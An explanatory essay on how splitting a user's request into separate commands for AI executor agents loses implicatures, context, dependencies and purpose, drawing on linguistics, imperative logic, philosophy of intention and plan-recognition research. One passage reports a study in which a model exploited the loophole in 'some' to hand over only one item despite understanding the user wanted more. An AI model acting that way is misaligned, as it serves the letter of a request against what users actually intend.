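Linguists disagree about where some implicatures come from, and the two main views make different predictions about splitting. On Grice's view, which Geurts and van Tiel defend, hearers derive implicatures by asking why the speaker produced the whole utterance. Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector hold that many arise inside clauses. They propose that grammar contains a silent operator meaning roughly "only", which can attach to part of a sentence and make "some" mean "only some". Chemla and Spector, in *Experimental detection of embedded implicatures*, describe the resulting inferences as ordinary entailments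 of the sentence.

The dispute concerns words with a stronger alternative, such as "some" (versus "all") and "or" (versus "and"). Suppose the manager writes "Delete some of the drafts in every client's folder." On the whole-utterance view, the agent compares this with "Delete all of the drafts in every client's folder" and concludes that the manager doesn't want that. The agent could still delete every draft in a few clients' folders, as long as some drafts survive elsewhere. On the clause-level view, "some" normally means "some but not all" within the clause, so some drafts should survive in every folder.

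Suppose the orchestrator splits the job by client, writing "Delete some of the drafts in the Hadley folder" and a similar command for each of the other clients. Each command is now a complete utterance, so on the whole-utterance view it conveys that some of that client's drafts should stay. The manager's sentence didn't convey that limit, so on this view splitting has added it. On the clause-level view, the manager's sentence already conveyed the limit, and every executor receives it intact.

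Geurts and van Tiel describe an experiment from 2009 that used a sentence of the same form, "All the squares are connected with some of the circles." In the picture beside it, lines joined one square to every circle. The sentence is false of this picture if "some" means "some but not all" inside the clause, yet every participant judged it true. Chemla and Spector defend the clause-level view with their own experiments. After reviewing the experiments on both sides, Geurts and van Tiel conclude that the evidence favours Grice.

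Both sides accept that readings inside a clause sometimes occur. One example they discuss is a pricing rule. In its first half, you pay $20 if you take salad or dessert, and its second half adds a surcharge for anyone who has both. Here "or" has to mean "or but not both". Geurts and van Tiel treat such readings as unusual cases in which context narrows the meaning of a word. Chierchia agrees that people don't normally read "or" this way in an if-clause until a continuation forces them to. Both views predict that if an orchestrator gives each half of the rule to a different billing agent, the agent with the first half will mistakenly charge $20 to a customer who takes both.

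They also agree on the implicatures that matter most for the project folder. Chierchia accepts Grice's account of exchanges such as "Who stole the steak?" "The dog looks happy." The connection between the auditors and the folder is of this kind, because a hearer has to ask why the manager mentioned them together. No single clause contains that connection, so on either view it is lost when the parts stand alone. The clause-level view doesn't help much with quantity words either if the orchestrator replaces "some of the drafts" with file names, because that removes the word "some".

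### Writing every implicature out

An orchestrator could try to prevent these losses by writing each implicature as another command, such as "Keep the final versions" or "Copy the contract before anyone clears the folder." This sometimes works well. "Keep the final versions" is short, the orchestrator can be fairly sure the user wants this, and the executor can follow it without knowing about the audit.

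But an implicature becomes harder to cancel once it is written down as a command. Suppose that on Saturday the manager adds, "The client wants everything from this project gone." This cancels the earlier suggestion that the final versions should stay, but the command "Keep the final versions" is still on the executor's list and now conflicts with what the manager wants. To resolve the conflict, someone has to know that the orchestrator inferred the command and the manager didn't order it. The orchestrator could mark it as a default that holds unless the manager says otherwise. That handles explicit cancellation, but circumstances can also cancel an implicature, and the executor would have to recognise them without help.

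Open-ended implicatures are even harder to write down. If an orchestrator adds "We are tidying up for visitors", it replaces several possible explanations with its own guess, and the executor can't tell that it is a guess.

There are also many assumptions to state. The manager probably assumes that the agent will spare sole copies, files that belong to another team, files the firm must keep by law and files a colleague has open. The agent also shouldn't follow a shortcut out of the folder and delete what it finds there. Each assumption is easy to write down once somebody has thought of it, but people tend to notice them only when a case comes up, just as they leave requirements out of instructions for software. Many also need exceptions. A rule to spare recently edited files would protect the whole folder if a backup program had changed every file's date overnight.

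Every added command also has its own implicatures. "Keep the signed contracts" suggests that unsigned ones can go. If the orchestrator adds "Keep unsigned contracts that are still under negotiation", the executor may conclude that it can delete the rest, including a rejected offer that the firm needs for a dispute. As the list grows, it looks more complete and its remaining gaps look more deliberate. The orchestrator can correct that impression by adding "This list is not complete, so use your judgement", but then the executor needs the purpose and the context to work out what is missing, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary. Writing implicatures out therefore makes most sense for a few limits that the orchestrator is sure of and where a breach would do serious harm.

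### How well language models draw implicatures

An orchestrator has to write down more when a model can infer less. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could infer a yes or no from indirect replies, such as "I wore gloves" in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" People averaged 86%, while models without instruction training scored little better than chance. GPT-4, added in a later revision of the paper, reached about 82%.

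*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) reused these exchanges in a larger test in English and Chinese. The test also includes utterances that break one of Grice's maxims to convey something extra, taken from television comedy and from short scenarios written for testing. The table gives English results for four of the eight models, with any built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

| | Yes-or-no replies | Broken maxims, written scenarios | Broken maxims, television dialogue |
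|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86% | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63% | 63% | 45% |
| Ten native speakers | – | – | 79% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than native speakers on five of the six dialogue tests, which covered humour, irony and maxims in two languages. The smaller models did much worse, which matters for splitting requests because developers often give the simple parts of a job to a cheaper model. When models misread the dialogue, they chose the literal meaning more often than people who misread it did.

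*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) also tested cancellation. In one example, Bo offers to help and Aya says, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks," which suggests that Bo could buy them. The suggestion weakens when Aya adds that Cai must have got around to it by now. Models matched people on the step from "some" to "not all", but two of them did so perfectly without seeing the sentence, so a high score on that step may not show any inference. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that tests using only "some" and "all" may overestimate what models can do.

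Transcripts of real telephone conversations were much harder. People recognised 78% of the implicatures in them, and the best model recognised 60%. People both recognised the implicature and became less sure of it after the cancelling remark in 72% of cases, compared with 40% for the best model and 32% for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 figure may be too low, because it comes from ten sampled answers per question and could miss small changes in confidence. Still, a model that is slow to drop an implicature could keep protecting the final versions after the manager no longer wanted them.

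Models can also infer too much. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) placed the same question in different situations and asked what the speaker meant. On 400 hard cases, GPT-5 scored 62%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and o3 scored 67%, against 88% for people. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the correct answer was the one most human annotators chose. In one case, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

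Better prompts may help. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that people rated a model's answers as more relevant when the prompt drew its attention to implicature. But a model that understands an implicature may still not act on it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, and having 10,000 to give away made no difference. When the researchers asked it separately what the user wanted, it always answered more than one. Other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, handed over more than one. All of these models are now old. An executor with a competing instruction, such as to keep costs down, could likewise do the least that a command's wording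 allows.

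## Commands that depend on context and on each other

Splitting a request can separate a command from its context and from other commands it depends on. Without the context, an executor can go wrong before it draws any implicature, because the words of a command may not settle what it refers to. A program that didn't receive the previous sentence can't tell what "Delete it" refers to. Similarly, "Clear the folder" may be a sensible command only if someone has already copied the contract.

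### Words that need a situation

A context-dependent directive is a command whose meaning depends on the situation or the earlier conversation. Pronouns are the most obvious source of this dependence. Ellipsis is another, as in "And the Hadley one too", which has no verb. "Send the auditors the usual" makes sense only to someone who knows what the firm sent last year. Words such as "all" and "any" normally have an unstated limit. A manager looking at one folder who writes "Delete all the files" doesn't mean every file the firm owns.

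The manager's original request was "Clear out the old project folder before the auditors come on Monday." Several of its words could change their meaning if an executor met them in a command on their own:

| Words | What the manager might mean | What an executor might take them to mean |
|---|---|---|
| "the folder" | the one they discussed yesterday | any folder that fits the description |
| "old" | belonging to the project that ended in spring | having the earliest date on the drive |
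| "clear out" | remove what is in this folder | remove the subfolders and the folder itself too |
| "the auditors" | the outside accountants | the firm's own audit team, who come on another day |
| "Monday" | three days from now | the first Monday after the executor reads the command |

An orchestrator can prevent most of these mistakes by replacing "Monday" with a date and "the old project folder" with the folder's exact location, which makes the atomic command clearer than the manager's sentence. But some phrases refer to things that aren't settled yet. If the manager writes on Friday, "On Sunday night, delete any drafts that are still there," a list of file names made on Friday will include drafts that colleagues finish over the weekend and omit new ones.

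Unstated limits are harder to replace, because the same words can express two different commands. In *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II* (2011), the philosopher Peter Vranas discusses the sentence "do not wake me up", which can mean either "do not wake me up, no matter what" or "if there is no emergency, do not wake me up". Only the first forbids waking the speaker during a house fire. An orchestrator that passes on the sentence unchanged leaves the executor to choose between the two meanings.

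### Purposes inside other purposes

Names, dates and limits are not all that a conversation supplies. Grosz and Sidner (1986), in *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse*, proposed that a conversation falls into segments and that each segment has a purpose, which the speaker means the hearer to recognise. They described two relations between purposes:

- One purpose dominates another if achieving the second is meant to provide part of what achieves the first.
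- One purpose satisfaction-precedes another if it must be achieved before the other.

In their main example, an expert tells an apprentice how to remove a flywheel. The apprentice can't find one of the two screws that hold the wheel, then asks for a less awkward tool, and then has trouble getting the wheel off. Removing the flywheel dominates these three smaller purposes. Finding the screw comes before finding the tool, and both come before getting the wheel off. That last purpose dominates a fourth, learning to use a wheelpuller.

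A flat list of commands could preserve this order, but it wouldn't show what each command was for. The apprentice wanted another tool only to loosen the screws, so when he found an angle from which he could reach them, he loosened them without it and moved on. An executor given "Find another tool" as a separate command would have had no reason to stop looking.

Splitting a request may weaken even the order of its steps. Satisfaction-precedence requires the earlier purpose to succeed, but an executor may read a numbered list as a sequence of things to try. If step 1 is "Copy the contract" and the disk is full, such an executor could fail at step 1 and still clear the folder.

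Purposes also help hearers work out what words refer to. Near the end of the conversation, the expert tells the apprentice to loosen "the screw in the center". The apprentice mentioned two screws on the flywheel a few lines earlier, but the expert means a third one, on the wheelpuller. Grosz and Sidner explain this with a stack of things the speakers are attending to, with those that matter to the current purpose on top. An executor that received only this command would have no such stack and might loosen one of the flywheel's screws instead.

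Some sentences matter to a request without being commands. Grosz and Sidner imagine someone who asks for a trip to Palo Alto and adds, "I only fly on TWA." The hearer should treat this as a limit on which flights to book. If the speaker adds that fares go up tomorrow, that affects only when to book. An orchestrator that looked only for imperatives would find one command here and miss both the airline restriction and the reason to book today.

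Somebody who knows the larger purpose of a request can often work out the smaller ones. Grosz and Sidner assume that an apprentice who agrees to remove the flywheel also agrees to take whatever steps that requires, including ones that nobody mentions. But their theory covers only purposes that speakers want their hearers to recognise, which matters for the dishonest manager. Grosz and Sidner set aside private motives, which a speaker may prefer to hide.

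### When one command follows from another

There is still a good reason to split requests. Kit Fine points out in *Compliance and Command III* that people want to know what follows from information, but want instructions in a form that makes it clear how to carry them out. Short commands have that form, but it is hard to say when a set of them is a fair replacement for the original request.

Logic seems the natural place to look for an answer, but the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described an obstacle in 1938. An argument is normally valid if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion. Commands are neither true nor false, so it seems that no command can follow from another. Yet some plainly do. Vranas gives the example of an exam with six questions and these instructions:

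1. Answer exactly three questions.
2. Do not answer both question 3 and question 5.
3. Answer at least one even-numbered question.

Anyone who obeys the first two instructions will answer at most two of the three odd-numbered questions, and so must answer an even-numbered one. The third instruction therefore follows from the others, and the examiner could have left it out. Yet logical inference is usually defined in terms of truth, and commands are neither true nor false. This conflict is known as Jørgensen's dilemma. A standard response, as Vranas (2010) explains in *Imperatives, Logic of*, is to replace truth with a similar property that commands do have, such as satisfaction. "Go" is satisfied if the hearer goes and violated if the hearer doesn't. One command would then follow from another if satisfying the original guaranteed satisfying the new one.

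Alf Ross showed in 1941 that this test accepts too many inferences. Anyone who posts a letter has also satisfied "Post the letter or burn it", so by this test "Post the letter" implies "Post the letter or burn it". But the second command seems to allow burning the letter, which the first rules out.

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended the inference from "post the letter" to "post the letter or burn it". If somebody makes this inference and then burns the letter, Hare held that the mistake lies in forgetting the original command, not in the inference. That is a fair defense when a person has both commands in mind, but it doesn't help an executor that receives only "post the letter or burn it".

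An orchestrator is more likely to make this mistake by choosing a less specific word than by adding "or burn it." Suppose the manager writes "Archive the project folder" and the orchestrator sends "Empty the project folder." Archiving the files would satisfy the new command, but so would deleting them.

### "Put on your parachute and jump"

The satisfaction test also allows an orchestrator to send any part of a command by itself. Someone who obeys "Put on your parachute and jump" has jumped, so "Jump" passes the test. But nobody who gave the full order would want "Jump" carried out alone.

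Some philosophers accept splitting commands in this way. Harris (2021), in *Imperative inference and practical rationality*, holds that speakers use commands to produce intentions. On his view, an inference seems valid when anyone who has the intentions and beliefs expressed by the premises is rationally required to have those expressed by the conclusion. "Take out the trash" therefore follows from "Take out the trash and mow the lawn", because anyone who intends to do both intends to do each. By the same reasoning, a parachutist who intends to put on the parachute and jump intends to jump. But if the parachute turns out to be torn, a sensible person drops both intentions. An executor that was given only the intention to jump has no information connecting it to the parachute.

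According to Vranas, a reason strongly supports a command only if it favours every way of satisfying the command over every way of violating it. If someone has promised both to run and to smile, the promise strongly supports "Run and smile." To strongly support "Run" as well, it would have to favour running without smiling over smiling without running, and to strongly support "Smile", it would have to favour the reverse. It can't do both, so a reason can strongly support a whole command without strongly supporting each part. Vranas also defines weak support. For commands without an "if", a reason weakly supports one command if it strongly supports another that nobody could satisfy without satisfying the first. The promise weakly supports "Run", since keeping the promise requires running.

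Two kinds of inference correspond to these two kinds of support. Let S and V be the outcomes that satisfy and violate the original command, and S′ and V′ those that satisfy and violate the new one. If the original has no "if" in it and somebody could obey it, Vranas's results come to this:

- The new command follows weakly if V′ entails V, so that anyone who violates the new command also violates the original.
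- It follows strongly if, in addition, S′ entails S, so that anyone who satisfies the new command also satisfies the original.

"Jump" follows weakly from the parachute order, because staying in the plane violates both commands. It doesn't follow strongly, because someone can satisfy "Jump" by jumping without a parachute. Similarly, "Post it or burn it" doesn't follow strongly from "Post it", because burning the letter satisfies the first command and violates the second. Vranas thinks that people disagree about Ross's example because they waver between the two standards.

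The strong standard is too strict to use alone, because it lets no part of an "and" command stand by itself. It would also reject "Put on your parachute", although a person who puts on a parachute and then stays in the plane comes to no harm. But it allows commands with a condition. In *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I* (2008), Vranas argues that a hearer can satisfy, violate, or avoid a command such as "If you love me, kiss me". The hearer avoids it when the condition is false. The table applies both standards to three commands an orchestrator might send, and shows what an obedient executor would do if the parachute were torn.

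| Command | Follows weakly | Follows strongly | With a torn parachute, the executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump" | yes | no | jumps |
| "Put on your parachute" | yes | no | fails and reports the problem |
| "If your parachute is on, jump" | yes | yes | stays in the plane |

The second and third commands together are equivalent to the original order under Vranas's definition of "and", because a person violates the original exactly when they violate at least one of the two. An orchestrator could therefore divide the order between two executors without losing the connection. In the folder example, the corresponding pair would be "Copy the contract" and "If there is a copy of the contract, clear the folder."

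A request is separable if each part is worth doing even when the others fail, and inseparable otherwise. An orchestrator has to know why the user made the request to tell which kind it is, because both kinds can have the same grammar. "Take out the trash and mow the lawn" has the same form as the parachute order, but most people would be glad to have the lawn mowed even if the trash were still in the kitchen. However, if the speaker wants the house to look perfect for a photograph at noon and will otherwise cancel the photographer, doing only one of the jobs may be worthless.

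Many of the steps that agents write are means of fulfilling the request rather than parts of it. Harris gives the example of someone who says "Buy me a drink", adds that the hearer can't do so without going to the bar, and concludes, "So go to the bar!" Harris explains this by a rule of rationality, under which people who intend an end must also intend what they believe is necessary for it. The order to go to the bar therefore depends on the order to buy a drink. If the bar stops serving, there is no reason to go, but an executor given only "Go to the bar" would still set off.

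### Commands on a to-do list

The linguist Paul Portner instead proposes that a command adds an item to the hearer's to-do list, just as a statement adds to what the people in a conversation take for granted. On this view, hearers act rationally and cooperatively to the extent that they try to make the items on their lists true. One outcome is better than another if it achieves every item on the list that the other does and at least one more.

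Suppose the disk is full, so the executor can't copy the contract but can still clear the folder. If its list has two items, "copy the contract" and "clear the folder", clearing the folder is better than leaving it alone because it achieves one item instead of none, and the contract is lost. If the list has the single item "copy the contract and clear the folder", the executor can't achieve it and has no reason to clear anything. Portner's account can represent either list, but it doesn't settle which one the manager's words create.

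A person's list would usually include other items, such as keeping important documents safe. Clearing the folder would then achieve one item at the expense of another, and neither clearing it nor leaving it alone would be better. An executor with a short list has less of this protection. Portner also gives each hearer a separate list. If one executor has to copy the folder and another has to clear it, "copy and clear" can't simply go on either list, because neither executor is doing both jobs.

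Bernard Williams argued that commands can't accumulate on a list, because each command carries permissions that a later one may withdraw. "Archive the folder or delete it" lets the hearer delete it. If the speaker then says "Don't delete it", Williams would conclude that the speaker has changed their mind rather than added to the earlier command. *Is Imperative Inference Impossible?* replies that such permissions resemble implicatures, and that a speaker may narrow the choice for reasons other than a change of mind. An orchestrator faces a practical version of this dispute whenever a user sends a second message, because it has to decide whether the message adds to the commands already on the list or replaces some of them.

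### A system that splits calendar requests

Jhamtani, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Decomposition and Interpretation of Complex Utterances*, built a system at Microsoft that splits requests about calendars and email. Their test set, DeCU, contains 210 complex requests, such as "Exchange the timing of my meetings with Jane and Smith." The calendar software had no command for swapping meetings, so the system wrote four steps:

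1. Find the meeting with Jane.
2. Find the meeting with Smith.
3. Change the first meeting to the second one's start and end times.
4. Change the second meeting to the first one's start and end times.

Step 4 works only if "the first one's times" means the times that step 1 found. An executor that looked up Jane's meeting again after step 3 would find it in Smith's slot and leave both meetings there. The system avoids this by storing the result of each step under a name, such as s1, that later steps can use.

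It keeps the original request in view as well. The language model writes each step z and then turns it into a piece of program y before it writes the next one. If x is the user's request, it chooses step j from this probability distribution:

zⱼ ~ p(· | x, z₁ … zⱼ₋₁, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Each new step depends on the full request, the earlier steps and the program so far. The component that translates a step into code also receives the request and the earlier steps, unlike an executor that receives only "Delete file 14".

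The system writes the whole program without executing any of it, so it can't change course if step 1 finds no meeting with Jane. Jhamtani and colleagues name this as a limitation, and it means their tests contain no command that fails halfway.

On 200 test requests, the system produced a correct program 41% of the time. The same model scored 34% when it wrote the program directly, and 25% when it wrote out all the steps before any of the program. With GPT-4, the three scores were 49%, 35% and 37%. These models are long out of date. Most of the failures also had little to do with intent, because 54% of the first system's programs broke the software's rules, for example by calling functions that didn't exist. In a more relevant check of 40 sets of steps, one of the researchers judged 85% of the system's sets correct and sufficient for the request, compared with 98% of those that experts wrote.

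Some of the mistakes do show the system losing context. When a user asked to split off the last fifteen minutes of a noon meeting as a separate event, the system shortened the first meeting and created a second one without specifying its length. Another user wanted this week's one-to-one meetings to happen next week as well, and the system changed this week's meetings instead of creating new ones.

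The experts' steps show how much people leave unsaid in "any" and "all". One request was to decline any invitations that clash with the weekly team meeting. The team meeting overlaps with itself, so the experts had to tell the system not to decline it. Another request was to start the week's meetings with Abby and those with Dan five minutes later. The experts wrote one step for meetings with Abby and another for meetings with Dan but without Abby. Otherwise, a meeting with both people would have moved by ten minutes.

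### When splitting is safe

These cases suggest that an orchestrator can safely split a request among separate executors if each command refers to the same things when read alone as it does in the full request, and if completing only some of the commands would leave the user no worse off than completing none. If a command fails the second test, the orchestrator should attach a condition to it or wait for the result of the command it depends on before issuing it.

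The meetings with Abby and Dan are a counterexample to the rule as it stands. "Move this week's meetings with Abby back by five minutes" is clear and harmless, and so is the same command about Dan, but when both succeed they produce the wrong result. The rule must therefore also require that the commands together do what the request asked for and no more, whatever order the executors carry them out in.

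Even then, it may be too strict for ordinary work. Halfway through the swap, Jane and Smith are both booked for the same time, which is worse than leaving the calendar alone. People accept such risks all the time, and software can often reduce them by undoing the finished steps when a later one fails. Undoing steps works for a calendar but not for an email somebody has already read or a bin the executor has emptied.

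A deeper objection is that applying the rule requires knowing a good deal about the user's intent. Whether the manager would be worse off with a cleared folder and no copy of the contract depends on whether the firm has another signed copy and whether anyone still needs it. An orchestrator that doesn't know this may judge the two commands separable and send them without a condition. It can use the rule to identify which facts to ask about, but it still has to find them out.

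A condition can also be true without serving its purpose. "If there is a copy of the contract, clear the folder" is safe only if the copy is complete, readable and stored outside that folder. If the first executor saved the copy in the project folder, the condition is still true, and the second executor will delete both the original and the copy.

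## Why a list of steps does not settle its purpose

An executor that knew why the manager wanted a copy of the contract would see that a copy inside the project folder was no use. An executor that wasn't told could try to infer the reason from the commands, much as people guess what someone is trying to do by watching them. But different purposes often lead to the same steps, so the steps alone may not show which purpose the manager had.

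### Anscombe's man at the pump

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has poisoned the source. The house belongs to the leaders of a murderous regime, and the poisoner has told the man about the poison and about the better government that might follow their deaths. As the man pumps, his muscles contract, his arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe asks what he is doing.

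All of these descriptions are true, but only some of them describe things he does intentionally. Anscombe finds those by asking "Why?" He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the people in the house. Each answer is a wider description of the same action. The rhythm is not part of this series. In *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life that reprints the passage, the man is asked about the rhythm and says he didn't realise he was tapping it out.

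Other men could make the same movements, and an observer who saw only the arm and the pump couldn't tell any of the men apart. One might know nothing about the poison. Another might know about it and say, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job." By Anscombe's test, this answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, though she questions whether people can settle what they intend just by announcing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), however, holds that a paid pumper who carries on after learning about the poison does poison the household intentionally, even if he doesn't want to harm them.

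The same "Why?" questions have different answers for the two managers in the project folder example:

| | Tidy manager | Dishonest manager |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes file 14 | in order to empty the folder | in order to empty the folder |
| It empties the folder | in order to tidy the shared drive | in order to destroy the invoices |
| The manager wants this | in order to be ready for visitors | in order to mislead the auditors |

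A list of commands such as "Delete file 14" gives the order of the steps but not their purpose. Telling the executor that the aim is to empty the folder wouldn't help much, because two managers could want that for different reasons. The executor would have to know why the manager wants the folder emptied.

The executor wouldn't need to know everything the manager hopes for. The man at the pump hopes that the deaths will lead to good government, but he has no clear idea how. In *The Intention of Intention*, Millgram (2026) reads Anscombe as placing that hope outside the action for this reason. A manager may likewise hope that a tidy drive will somehow help the firm prosper, and the executor can tidy the drive without knowing that.

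An orchestrator works through these levels from the top down, starting with an end and looking for means. The question "Why?" leads from the means back to the end, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) notes is the reverse order. Finding the means is often easy, since anyone who wants to empty a folder has to remove the files. Inferring the end from the means is harder because people remove files for many reasons.

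### Plans that are still incomplete

Gabriel drew on Michael Bratman's view that plans are usually partial, which also explains what the upper levels do for someone partway through a task. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of someone who decides to pick up a book at a bookshop but hasn't decided which route to take or whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. The person will settle these details with smaller plans that serve the larger one.

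The larger plan limits what a person needs to think about. Someone who has decided to buy a book has to work out how to get it, and can ignore options that would prevent that. If they plan to spend all their cash at lunch, they can't also plan to pay cash for the book, but they can still plan to buy it with a card. If an orchestrator sent "Pay for lunch with all the cash" to one executor and "Pay for the book in cash" to another, each command would look reasonable, but the second executor would have no cash to use. Without the larger plan, it wouldn't know that it could pay another way.

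Bratman and colleagues also want an agent to reconsider its plans when something unexpected happens, though not every time, or it would never finish anything. The agent therefore needs to know which surprises matter. If the manager wants to keep the firm's records in order, a signed contract in the folder matters a great deal, but a duplicate of last year's holiday rota probably doesn't. An executor given only the command "Delete file 14" has no way to judge the difference.

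Millgram explains that Bratman treats an intention as a mental state that directs what a person does, while Anscombe denies that it is separate from the action. On both accounts, a step gets its purpose from the larger whole it belongs to, which an orchestrator leaves out when it sends only the steps.

### Seeing every step

Plan recognition is the task of inferring someone's goal from what they do or say. It might seem that an observer could manage it just by collecting all the steps, but Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, gives an example in which even that isn't enough. The observer knows about four activities:

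- Hiking involves going to the woods.
- Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods.
- Robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank.
- Cashing a cheque involves going to the bank.

An observer who sees someone get a gun and then go to a bank has seen every step of a robbery, but the person may be cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting trip.

Kautz reaches a conclusion by adding assumptions. One is that the observer knows every plan that could contain these steps. Another is that the person is carrying out as few separate plans as possible, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A robbery explains both steps with one plan, but the innocent explanation needs two, so the observer concludes that the person is robbing the bank. In a town full of hunters, that conclusion would usually be wrong. Kautz acknowledges that a probabilistic method has the advantage here because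 it can account for some plans being more common than others.

### How much a step reveals

Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. In an invented example, 1,000 managers give an agent the three folder commands, 950 of them to tidy up and 50 to destroy records. An observer who knows nothing else about one of these managers should put the chance that the manager is destroying records at 5%.

Let D mean that the manager is destroying records, T that the manager is tidying, and E the steps that the observer sees. P(D | E) is the probability of D given E, and Bayes' rule gives it as:

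P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / [P(E | D) × P(D) + P(E | T) × P(T)]

If both groups give the same steps, P(E | D) and P(E | T) are equal and cancel out, so the probability of D stays at 5%. A longer list that named every file in the folder wouldn't change this if both groups would have given it.

Now add the command "Delete the backup copies of these files too." Perhaps 10% of the tidy managers would ask for this, to save storage space, compared with 80% of those destroying records. The calculation becomes:

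P(D | E) = 0.80 × 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

The probability has risen from 5% to about 30%. The same result in numbers of managers is:

| | Tidying | Destroying records | Share destroying records |
|---|---|---|---|
| All managers | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Those who ask to delete the backups | 95 | 40 | 30% |
| Those who don't | 855 | 10 | 1% |

One telling step can therefore be stronger evidence of a user's purpose than any number of ordinary ones. But even among the 135 managers who want the backups deleted, tidying is more than twice as likely as destroying records, so an agent that refused them all would turn away 95 honest people.

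The result also depends on facts that aren't in the list. In a firm that pays a lot for storage, 40% of tidy managers might want the backups deleted, and the same command would then raise the probability only to about 10%. To interpret the step, the observer has to know how common each purpose is and how people with each purpose behave.

Several telling steps together can be stronger evidence than one alone. Suppose a second command is also eight times as common among the managers destroying records, and that within each group, managers who ask for one of these commands are no more or less likely to ask for the other. Together, the two commands would raise the probability that a manager is destroying records to about 77%. If the orchestrator gives each of these two commands to a different executor, along with the three folder commands, each executor can reach only 30%.

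### Working backwards from sensible choices

An observer who has never counted such managers can still estimate how likely each group is to ask for a step by assuming that people choose sensible means to their ends. Deleting backups does little to tidy a shared drive, but someone who wants to destroy a record has to delete every copy. Inverse planning formalizes this reasoning by modeling how a sensible agent would pursue each possible goal, then using Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal from its actions.

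In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people reason in a similar way. People watched animations of figures moving through simple mazes towards objects. In one experiment, they judged a figure's goal as it moved. In another, they judged afterwards what its goal had been, and in a third they used its earlier movements to predict what it would do next. The researchers compared these judgments with the predictions of computer models, which assumed that every movement took effort and that figures usually, though not always, took an efficient route. Under these assumptions, a figure that walked past one object was probably heading for another.

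The models predicted people's judgments with what Baker and colleagues call surprising accuracy, which suggests that people's guesses about goals are roughly rational in simple settings. But a maze has only a few possible goals. Baker and colleagues call the general problem "ill-posed", meaning that the actions alone don't determine the answer, and say that solving it takes strong prior knowledge of what people are likely to want. They give the example of a head chef who sends a cook to fetch two raw eggs. The request makes equal sense for a frittata or a soufflé, so assuming that the chef is sensible doesn't help the cook work out which dish the chef intends to make.

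An executor told to "delete file 14" can't tell why the user wants it deleted, just as someone told to fetch eggs can't tell what they are for. The order of the steps sometimes gives a better clue. A manager who has the invoices deleted first, and only then asks for the rest, may care about the invoices in particular. An orchestrator would remove that clue by sorting the files alphabetically or sending them to different executors at once.

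*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that uses this method to follow instructions. In one test setting, a person is trying to reach one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors. The person says, "Can you pass me the red key?", but there are several red keys. An assistant that took the words literally might pick up any of them. CLIPS uses both the request and the person's movements so far to infer their likely plan, and picks up the key that fits it.

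In simplified form, it calculates:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A language model estimates the last term, the probability that someone with a given plan would use those words. CLIPS weights each possible goal by its probability and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost to the person, so it can act without settling on one goal. In tests, it inferred goals more accurately and gave more useful help than both GPT-4V, now a very old model, and a system that considered only the person's actions. Its inferences were also close to those of human judges.

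CLIPS had advantages that an executor usually lacks. It could watch the person, read their own words, and use a complete list of possible goals. It also did not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wanted because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, an assistant that did so might conclude from not having moved yet that the person didn't need its help.

An executor can make a similar mistake with steps the orchestrator added. If an orchestrator deletes the backups whenever anyone asks it to clear a folder, that command appears just as often on the tidy managers' lists as on the others, so the executor should keep the probability of D at 5%. An executor that thought the manager had asked for the deletion would wrongly raise it to 30%.

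### People who want their purpose recognised

CLIPS assumes that the person is cooperating with it and chooses words to make their meaning clear. Not every observer can assume this. Kautz distinguishes two kinds of plan recognition, using terms from Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen. In intended recognition, the observer can assume that people are deliberately acting to make their intentions clear. In keyhole recognition, the observer has to infer the plan without this help, like someone watching through a keyhole.

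*Beyond question answering* (Cohen, Perrault and Allen, 1982) starts from the observation that people who consult a computer expect it to respond to goals and plans they haven't stated. In Perrault and Allen's railway station example, the clerk can often rely on intended recognition, because a traveller who asks about a train usually wants the clerk to see why. Someone who reads a log of deleted files a month later has to rely on keyhole recognition, which means inferring the user's purpose from actions that weren't meant to convey it.

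Grice's inferences from what a speaker leaves out work only when the speaker intends the observer to recognize their purpose. People who aren't thinking about an observer have no reason to mention what the observer would need to know, so their silence reveals much less.

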